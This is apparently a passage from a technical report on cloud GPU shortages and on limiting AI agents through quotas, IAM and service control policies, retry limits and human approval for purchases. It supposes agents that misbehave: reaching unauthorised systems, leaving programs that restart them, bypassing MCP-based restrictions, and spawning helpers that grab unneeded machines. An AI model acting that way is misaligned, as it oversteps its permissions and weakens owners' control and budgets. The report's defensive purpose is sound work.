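Three of them concern Azure. Gabsi (2026), in *Azure VM AllocationFailed*, could not start an existing machine whose name suggests that it had an H100. A Microsoft moderator replied that such shortages are typically temporary but that Azure does not guarantee when they will be resolved. KUPS (2026), in *This issue happens when I stop/deallocate the VM*, got the same error after deallocating a GPU machine. Atatrah (2026), in *Failed to start virtual machine*, had turned a machine off and on every day for a long time before it failed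 to start. The account had enough quota, but a moderator explained that Azure had no T4 GPUs free for the machine and called this expected behaviour.

Encache's *GPU Chat Blocked* (2026) describes a small project with three stopped GPU machines on AWS. The two g6e machines, which have L40S GPUs, would not restart. The third, an older g5, started at once, but the project's software had never tried it. The software had also discarded AWS's error message, so chat users kept seeing that the GPU was starting up. In *g6e.2xlarge InsufficientInstanceCapacity in eu-central-1*, another AWS customer who started and stopped an L40S machine as needed kept getting capacity errors in Frankfurt. Someone suggested Ireland, but the customer found that AWS didn't offer the machine there.

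A stopped machine can be harder to start than a new one. Its disks are in one zone, so the customer can't follow the usual advice to let the provider choose the zone, but can change the machine's type while it is off. Fly.io, a smaller cloud provider, ties a stopped machine to a single server. In *"No GPUs available to fulfill request", unable to restart/start GPU machines* (2025), a customer's L40S machines in Chicago often failed to start even though the region had capacity for seven. A reply suggested destroying and recreating them to reach a different server, but said that success would depend on chance.

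Google's customers have had the same problem. In *Unable to Create Instance with NVIDIA T4 GPU in Any Region/Zone*, vulture903 describes searching many regions in late 2024 before finding a T4 in Salt Lake City. The machine ran for a few hours but would not start again after vulture903 stopped it.

A machine can be hard to restart after even a short stop. In *VM instance is currently unavailable*, tacoma50 reports stopping an ordinary Google machine for five minutes and then waiting hours to get one running again, with a different configuration.

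Suppose a zone is full except for the machine that a customer has just released, and other customers request that type at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that the machine is still free after *t* minutes is:

chance still free = e^(−t/10)

This gives a 74 per cent chance that the machine is still available after three minutes, 37 per cent after ten and about 0.2 per cent after an hour. In a busier zone, another customer takes it sooner. A customer who stops a machine for an hour's maintenance will almost certainly have to wait until someone else releases one.

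### Deleting a machine before creating its replacement

Many companies describe their cloud machines in a configuration file and use an infrastructure tool to make the real machines match it. Some changes require replacing a machine. On Azure, for example, customers must delete and re-create a machine to move it to a different availability set, a group of machines that Azure spreads across its hardware so that one fault doesn't stop them all. Terraform, one of the most widely used infrastructure tools, deletes the old machine first unless the customer configures it to create the new one first.

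Suppose the AWS account with 768 vCPUs of P quota runs one p5.48xlarge, which serves a company's chatbot. An engineer, or an agent, edits the file to use a newer machine image, the copy of the operating system and software that a machine starts from. The tool then works through the change:

1. It deletes the old machine. AWS takes back the server, and the account's quota use falls from 192 vCPUs to zero.
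2. Another customer's request takes the server.
3. The tool requests the new machine. The quota would allow four, but the zone has none free, so AWS returns a capacity error.
4. The tool reports the error and stops. The chatbot is offline.

Reversing the edit doesn't bring the chatbot back, because the tool would have to create a new machine from the old image and would run into the same shortage. AWS also deletes the machine's main disk by default, so anything saved only there is lost. A larger quota wouldn't help at any step.

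The tool could instead create the new machine first and delete the old one once the new one works. This requires spare quota for one more machine and a free machine in the zone.

| Other machines free? | Spare quota? | Delete first | Create first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Short interruption | No interruption |
| Yes | No | Short interruption | Update fails; old machine keeps running |
| No | Yes | Offline if another customer takes the old machine | Update fails; old machine keeps running |
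| No | No | Offline if another customer takes the old machine | Update fails; old machine keeps running |

Creating first is safer in every row, because the worst result is that the company keeps its old version. But it doesn't work when an account is already using its whole quota. An account running four p5.48xlarge machines uses 768 vCPUs and would need a quota of 960 to start a fifth. If the owner keeps the quota at 768 to restrain an agent, the old machine has to be deleted first, but if the owner raises it, the quota will no longer stop the agent from starting a fifth machine at any time.

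The customer can also reserve the capacity before giving it up. Keinan (2026), in *Don't Lose Your GPUs During Maintenance*, recommends covering the running machines with an open AWS reservation before maintenance and cancelling it afterwards. Half an hour of maintenance on a p5.48xlarge would cost about $28 in idle time, very little compared with the cost of hours offline. Keinan also warns that a company updating a group of machines one at a time without a reservation can end up with fewer machines than it started with.

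### Routine commands from an agent

A company may require approval before an agent deletes a machine but let it stop machines freely, because a stop is normally reversible. During a shortage, stopping a GPU machine can have much the same effect on the service as deleting it, although the disks survive.

Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its cloud bill, and the agent finds a p5.48xlarge that nobody has used since Friday evening. Stopping it for 60 hours saves about $3,300. If the zone is full on Monday morning, the team that uses the machine can't work until another becomes available. The agent followed its instructions and used a command that the company considered safe.

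Simple automation already causes this problem. In Encache's project, a program stops a GPU machine after ten minutes without a certain kind of activity. Chat messages don't count, so the program can switch off a machine that people are using, and the project may not be able to restart it.

An agent that follows the provider's advice after a failed restart can lose more machines. Suppose four GPU machines run close together in an AWS placement group, and the agent stops one that then won't restart. AWS's *How EC2 instance stop and start works* advises stopping every machine in the group and starting them all again, so that AWS can look for hardware with room for all four. Microsoft gives similar advice for availability sets, and the moderator who answered Gabsi repeated it. The advice makes sense if another part of the zone has space, but otherwise the customer has released three working machines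 to recover one and may end up with none.

Before stopping a machine, an agent can check whether the machine has a reservation, but not whether the zone will have an available GPU afterwards. The person who approves the command needs to know that the restart may fail, which isn't obvious from the word "stop".

### Cutting off a suspect agent without losing the GPU

The same risk gives owners a reason to hesitate when they suspect an agent is misbehaving. Suppose four linked p5.48xlarge machines are running a training job that is two days from finishing, and an agent runs its own model on one of them. The owner notices the agent trying to reach systems it has no reason to use. Stopping that machine would stop the agent, but the owner might wait days for another and miss the job's deadline.

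This motive is plausible but not documented. The individual reports come from customers who had trouble with ordinary work, not from people dealing with a suspect agent. The motive also doesn't apply when the agent runs on an ordinary server and calls a hosted model, because the owner can stop that server without giving up a GPU.

Even when the agent does run on a scarce GPU, the owner has several ways to restrain it and keep the machine:

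- **Revoke its credentials.** The agent can no longer start, stop or buy cloud machines. Programs already running continue, and temporary credentials may work until they expire unless the owner cancels those too.
- **Isolate the machine's network.** The agent can't reach other systems or send data out. The training job also loses its links to the other three machines, so it has to pause, but the company keeps all four.
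- **End the agent's process.** The training job can continue. This is the least reliable method if the agent had administrator access, because it may have left another program that starts it again.

Azure customers can also power the machine off without deallocating it. This stops every program on the machine but keeps the GPU, and the customer still pays the normal hourly price. On AWS, the owner can reserve the capacity and then stop the machine. The owner should revoke the agent's credentials before doing so, or the agent might use the reserved capacity to start another machine.

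Isolation also preserves data that may show what the agent did. Stopping the machine erases its memory and, on AWS, the data on disks inside the server. A reboot keeps the GPU but still erases the memory, and it may restart the agent.

These options remove most of the reason for delay, because the owner can cut the agent off within minutes and decide later what to do with the machine. The conflict is harder to avoid if the owner no longer trusts anything on the machine and has to rebuild it, which may mean giving up the server. An owner who hasn't prepared these steps and knows only how to press Stop also still faces the conflict.

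Stopping the machine may not be enough. If it belongs to an AWS Auto Scaling group, AWS treats a stopped machine as unhealthy and replaces it, and the replacement may start with the same agent installed. The stop command can also be slow. In May 2025, a faulty configuration change delayed Google's systems for creating, modifying and deleting machines in two US regions, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). At worst, a typical operation took minutes instead of seconds, and the slowest took hours. Machines that were already running carried on normally, so a misbehaving agent's machine would have kept running during the delay.

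### Keeping idle machines

Customers who have trouble restarting machines may decide never to stop them. KUPS asked Microsoft whether to keep the GPU machine allocated. *How to Deal With Capacity Issues in Microsoft Azure* (Kroeze, 2025) advises customers to keep their machines running during a shortage and to consider turning off autoscaling. When Azure's East US region ran short in May 2026, Workspot told customers in *Azure East US Capacity Constraints Impacting Virtual Desktop Availability* (2026) that running desktops were safe unless someone restarted or redeployed them. It suggested disabling the feature that pauses unused desktops, although this could cost more.

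The extra cost can be worth paying. Suppose a zone has no p5.48xlarge free a third of the time, a customer who finds it full waits 12 hours on average, and each hour without the machine costs the company $1,000. Stopping the machine then has an expected cost of:

1/3 × 12 hours × $1,000 = $4,000

At about $55 an hour, the customer would have to leave the machine off for roughly 73 hours to save that much, so it would make sense to keep it running overnight and through most weekends.

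But if every customer keeps machines it isn't using, the shortage gets worse. Suppose a zone has 100 machines and 120 customers, each of whom needs one machine 60 per cent of the time. If customers release machines when they finish, about 72 are in use at any moment and everyone can nearly always get one. If the first 100 customers keep theirs, only about 60 are in use, about 40 sit idle, and the other 20 customers get none. No single customer can fix this by releasing a machine, because someone else would take it and keep it.

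Kroeze and Workspot offer advice without measurements, and Workspot's advice concerns ordinary desktops. Nobody has counted how many GPUs customers hold idle for this reason. A forgotten machine looks the same in the usage figures as one the company is deliberately holding, so an agent that cuts costs could easily stop the wrong one.

### Recovery after an outage

When a zone fails, its customers all look for replacement machines at once. On 20 October 2026 a cable fault cut power to a Google data centre in London, and a misconfigured controller prevented the backup generators from starting. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the zone europe-west2-b went down at 7 a.m. and that demand surged in the two neighbouring zones within minutes. Some customers tried to move their machines and failed, partly because those zones lacked capacity. Google's engineers gave priority to customers with active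 reservations. The report doesn't discuss GPUs separately.

When a zone fails, how many customers can recover depends on how full the surviving zones are. Suppose a region has three zones with 100 machines each. If customers use 60 machines in each zone and one zone fails, the other two have 80 free to replace the 60 lost. If customers use 95 in each zone, as might happen with scarce GPUs, only ten are free, and about nine in ten of the lost machines can't be replaced. With *n* equal zones, everyone can recover only if the zones are at most (*n* − 1)/*n* full, which is two-thirds for three zones.

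Another region may have more capacity, but the customer needs quota there to use it. Kroeze notes that when Azure's West Europe region has a problem, its paired region also starts to fill up. A reservation helps only if its location is still working. Google listed reservations in the failed zone among the things that became unavailable in London, so a customer who wanted protection had to be paying for idle machines in a second zone before the outage.

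In the London outage, customers who kept their existing machines got them back before anyone could create new ones in the failed zone. Power returned to the data halls at 8:20 a.m., but Google spent hours checking and repairing storage. It brought existing machines back between 12:01 and 12:29 p.m., and customers could create new ones by 12:46. An agent or tool that deleted an unreachable machine and requested another would have missed the earlier restoration.

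An outage can also block replacements while existing machines keep running. During AWS's October 2025 outage, a software fault produced capacity errors, and new launches failed from 2:25 to 10:36 a.m., according to AWS. Customers who had stopped their GPU machines overnight to save money probably couldn't restart them until the fault was over, even if the zone had plenty of GPUs.

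## Limits that hold when GPUs are plentiful

An owner can judge an agent's permissions by asking what they would allow if the provider had unlimited hardware. In the earlier formula, this means leaving out the number of free machines. The number requested drops out too, because a faulty agent may request any number:

most machines the agent could start = min(total quota left, machines affordable)

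The total covers every region and every kind of rental. Suppose an agent's account has a P-family quota of 768 vCPUs in each of three regions. The agent could start 12 p5.48xlarge machines, with 96 H100s, at about $660 an hour, before counting spot machines or Capacity Blocks. If the owner wouldn't accept that, the permissions are too broad. This is true even if the agent's requests have long failed, because failures caused by a shortage don't show what the agent would do with the machines.

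While GPUs are scarce, applying this rule blocks no work, because the shortage limits the agent before its quota does. Once more GPUs become available, the lower quota can block legitimate work that could have used them. The rule also conflicts with the usual advice on reliability. AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management* treats quota errors as something to prevent and recommends adjusting quotas to fit the workload. That suits a website, but the owner of an agent's account may want a quota error to occur.

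### Permission to start and permission to buy

AWS customers control what each set of credentials can do by writing policies, which allow or deny particular API calls. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EC2* lists separate permissions for starting machines, creating a reservation, buying a Capacity Block and extending one. An owner can therefore let an agent start machines without letting it reserve or buy any. A policy can also attach conditions to a permission, but the available conditions differ:

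| Permission | A policy can restrict | A policy can't restrict |
|---|---|---|
| RunInstances (start machines) | Machine type, region, zone, kind of rental | Number of machines |
| CreateCapacityReservation | Machine type, region, zone, number of machines, end date, open or targeted | Total across several reservations |
| PurchaseCapacityBlock | Region, labels attached to the block | Machine type, number of machines, length, price |

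No policy condition limits how many machines an agent starts, so the quota must. The limit on reservations applies to each request, so an agent restricted to one machine per reservation could still make four reservations. These count against the on-demand quota, which caps the total. A policy can also require every reservation to have an end date, so a forgotten one eventually stops costing money.

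Permission to buy Capacity Blocks is much harder to limit. One p5.48xlarge for one day costs about $1,000 at the July rate, and the largest possible block costs about $11.6 million. No policy condition can allow the small purchase and refuse the large one, although the account's Capacity Block quota may be too low for the large one. The safest choice is to deny the agent both PurchaseCapacityBlock and PurchaseCapacityBlockExtension. SageMaker training plans need their own rule because they belong to a different service.

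### Human approval for purchases

A purchase takes a single API call. According to AWS's *PurchaseCapacityBlock*, the call requires only the ID of the block on offer and the operating system its machines will use. If the agent has permission to make the call, the purchase will succeed whether or not the agent follows an instruction to ask a person first.

A stronger arrangement gives the agent permission to search for available blocks but not to buy them. The agent sends a person the offer's ID, price, dates and number of machines, and that person buys the block with credentials the agent doesn't have. This adds delay, so if the agent finds a block at 2 a.m. that starts half an hour later, the block may be gone before anyone is awake. The delay is easier to accept for Capacity Blocks, which the buyer can't cancel, than for a small immediate reservation, which the owner can cancel the next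 morning.

Some agents work with an employee's own credentials, which makes this split harder. AWS runs servers that connect agents to its services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI agents to use outside tools. One of these servers can make more than 15,000 different API calls. AWS marks requests that come through these servers, and a policy can refuse marked requests while still allowing the employee to make the same call directly. AWS's example policy lets an agent read stored files but not delete them, and an owner could write a similar rule for purchases. Separate credentials are safer, though, because an agent that can also run commands on the employee's computer might bypass these servers and make the call directly, and the rule wouldn't cover it.

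### Regions and machine types

A company with several AWS accounts can set rules for all of them with a service control policy (SCP). AWS's *SCP syntax* explains that an SCP sets the maximum permissions in an account, even for a user with full administrator access. An agent that gains administrator rights in its own account still can't start machines the SCP forbids.

AWS's *Example SCPs for Amazon Elastic Compute Cloud (Amazon EC2)* includes a rule that denies launches of every machine type except one small one. The owner of a GPU agent could change the rule to allow only p5.48xlarge and a few ordinary servers. The quota would then be easier to interpret, because 192 vCPUs of P quota could be used only for one p5.48xlarge.

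A customer can get around a rule that covers only launches by changing the type of a stopped machine. An agent could start a permitted server, stop it, change it to a GPU type and start it again. For this reason, Instruqt, a company that runs software training in cloud accounts, tells its customers to restrict ModifyInstanceAttribute as well as RunInstances.

Each region has its own quota, so restricting which regions an account can use can reduce the total number of machines it can launch. If an account has quota for one large machine in each of three regions, including Ohio, a service control policy (SCP) that denies launches outside Ohio cuts the maximum from three to one.

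Both kinds of rule make it harder to work around a shortage. Searching four regions instead of one was the most effective way to find a GPU in the traces, and an agent confined to Ohio can't do that. Company-wide rules also affect people who have nothing to do with the agent. AWS warns that developers who don't know about a restriction waste time working out why their launches fail. Some launch restrictions can also block AWS services that start machines for customers, so AWS publishes a policy that exempts three of these services. A company can avoid much of this by giving the agent its own account and applying the strictest rules only there.

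### Reservations meant for other work

An agent's machine can use a colleague's open reservation even if the launch request doesn't name it. The request could opt out, but RunInstances has no policy condition that requires this. A company can more reliably prevent the problem with a policy that requires every new reservation to be targeted, so that only launches that name it can use it.

The agent might still look up a reservation's ID and name it in a launch request. AWS's *Granting required permissions for Amazon EC2 resources* explains that the details in a request determine which permissions it needs. A policy can therefore deny any launch that names a reservation unless that reservation is labeled for the agent. The same policy should deny launches that name a group of reservations. These rules probably don't protect open reservations, because a launch can use one without naming it.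 The owner can keep the agent out of Capacity Blocks that colleagues have bought by restricting the agent to on-demand machines.

To use a targeted reservation, engineers have to name it in every launch. If they forget, the launch may fail for lack of capacity while the machines they have paid for sit idle.

### A limit on retries

AWS limits how fast an account can send launch requests, according to AWS's *run_instances*. The limit slows an agent down but doesn't make it stop trying, so the owner has to decide when it should stop.

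The retry limit needs both a maximum number of attempts and a deadline. Twelve attempts take about two hours at ten-minute intervals but nearly two weeks at one a day. Without a deadline, a machine might start after the job no longer needs it and sit idle, costing about $1,320 a day. When the agent gives up, it should also cancel any outstanding requests, because Spot requests, Google's managed instance groups and flex-start requests can all produce machines later without another call.

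An agent that holds its own credentials can ignore a retry limit or write a second program that restarts the count. The owner can instead give the credentials to a small launcher program that accepts requests from the agent, counts the attempts and stops at the deadline. The owner can test the launcher without waiting for a shortage, because AWS has a feature that deliberately returns errors to chosen API requests.

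A short retry deadline blocks a lot of legitimate work. In the earlier model, where outages last 12 hours on average, an agent that hits an outage and retries every ten minutes for two hours has about a 15 per cent chance of getting a machine (1 − (71/72)¹²). If it retries for a day, the chance is about 87 per cent. An owner who has already limited the agent to one machine can allow the longer deadline, because the worst result is one machine that arrives late.

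### Budget alerts

A quota or policy can stop a machine from starting, but a budget alert comes after the customer has spent the money. AWS updates its budget data up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, and warns that costs can pass the threshold before the alert arrives. Four p5.48xlarge machines could cost about $2,640 in 12 hours. If the agent has bought a Capacity Block, the owner can't cancel the purchase after getting the alert.

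AWS customers can also set a budget to respond automatically, such as by applying a policy that denies the agent further launches. That policy doesn't stop machines that are already running, so it doesn't release any GPUs. The automatic response also depends on the same delayed data.

Google's ordinary budgets also only send alerts unless the customer builds an automatic response, according to Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*. Google's stricter spend cap budgets block new use of a service once spending passes the limit. However, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists only four eligible services, and Compute Engine, which rents out GPU machines, isn't one of them. The list does include the Gemini API, so a spend cap can limit an agent that runs many helpers on Google's hosted models. Google says enforcement isn't instantaneous and the customer pays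 for any overrun.

Budgets are still useful for slow losses that every other rule permits, such as a single reserved machine that nobody uses.

### Checking a quota and a policy

The safest way to check a quota is with the command in AWS's *How can I request, view, and manage service quota increase requests*, which returns the account's current quota in one region without starting anything. The owner should run it for each region and each kind of rental. The published defaults aren't a reliable substitute, because AWS may give new or little-used accounts lower quotas.

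The owner also needs to know whether the quota can rise. In November 2025, AWS introduced a feature that adjusts quotas automatically as usage grows (AWS, 2025). Customers must opt in to this mode, and it doesn't support every quota. According to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, the feature requests an increase when usage passes a set threshold. An agent with quota for one machine uses all of it whenever it is working, so the feature could try to raise the limit on the first day. The owner should exclude that quota from the feature and deny the agent permission to request increases.

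A live test can confirm the figure. Suppose the quota allows one p5.48xlarge and none is running. The owner requests two, with the minimum also set to two so that AWS can't start just one. A VcpuLimitExceeded error confirms that the quota blocks the second machine, and nothing starts. A capacity error doesn't confirm the quota, so the owner has to rely on the figure from the command or try again later. If both machines start, the quota is higher than the owner thought. Deleting them within a minute keeps the cost under $2.

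A dry run can't replace this test. AWS promises only that a dry run checks permissions, so a request for 100 machines may return DryRunOperation in an account with quota for one. It is still a good way to test policies. The owner can use the agent's credentials to dry-run a launch in a forbidden region or of a forbidden instance type, and should get UnauthorizedOperation each time. The dry run has to include the same details as the real request, because one that doesn't name a colleague's reservation, for example, can't show whether the agent may use it.

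Owners should repeat these checks, because a policy can stop working without anyone editing it. Some customers had blocked agents by denying permissions specific to AWS's MCP server. AWS later changed how the server authorises requests and now warns that those rules "no longer have any effect".

### One machine needed, quota for four

Suppose an agent needs one p5.48xlarge, and its account's P-family quota in Ohio is 768 vCPUs, enough for four. The zone has been full for weeks. After each failed attempt, the agent starts another helper program that also keeps requesting a machine, and four helpers are now running. At 9 a.m. another customer releases four machines.

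All four helpers succeed, and the account starts being charged about $220 an hour, including $165 for machines the agent doesn't need. The table shows what different controls would change by 9 p.m.

| Controls | Machines running | Wasted by 9 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Quota for four | Four | $1,980 |
| Quota for four, with a budget alert | Four, at least until the alert arrives | Up to $1,980 |
| Quota for four, only p5.48xlarge in Ohio allowed | Four | $1,980 |
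| Quota for one, but the agent can buy Capacity Blocks | One, plus any in a block | Nothing, or $27,907 if it buys four machines for a week |
| Quota for one, no purchases, only p5.48xlarge in Ohio allowed | One | Nothing |

The region and type rules don't help on their own because all four machines are of the permitted type and in the permitted region. They matter once the quota is down to one, because a helper that gets a quota error might then try Oregon or a different GPU. A two-hour retry limit shared by all the helpers would also have prevented the waste, but it would have expired weeks earlier and left the agent without the one machine it needed.

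Lowering the quota may take planning. On AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, a SageMaker customer was advised to open a support case to lower a quota. Until the quota is lowered, an owner can deny the agent permission to start GPU machines and have a person start the one the agent needs.

### When scarce GPUs appear for a day

The lower quota delays the agent's work if that work could have used all four machines. Suppose a training job takes 40 hours on one machine and 10 hours on four. With quota for one machine, the agent leaves three for other customers and finishes 30 hours later. The owner can ask for more quota that morning, but AWS says an increase might take a couple of days, and the machines may be gone by then.

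A company can reduce this drawback by keeping quota for four machines in a separate account where only people can start them. When capacity appears, an engineer can move the job there within minutes. AWS has to approve the quota for that account too. An engineer also has to be available, which would often be hard to arrange in the Virginia zone where Li and colleagues found spot H100s mostly at night.

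The owner could instead approve the larger job in advance. The launcher program would hold the credentials for the second account and could start up to four machines for this job, for no more than 12 hours, at any time before Friday. The agent could then use machines that become available at 3 a.m., and could spend at most about $2,640 on them. The company would have to write and maintain the launcher, and a fault in it could let the agent use the whole four-machine quota.
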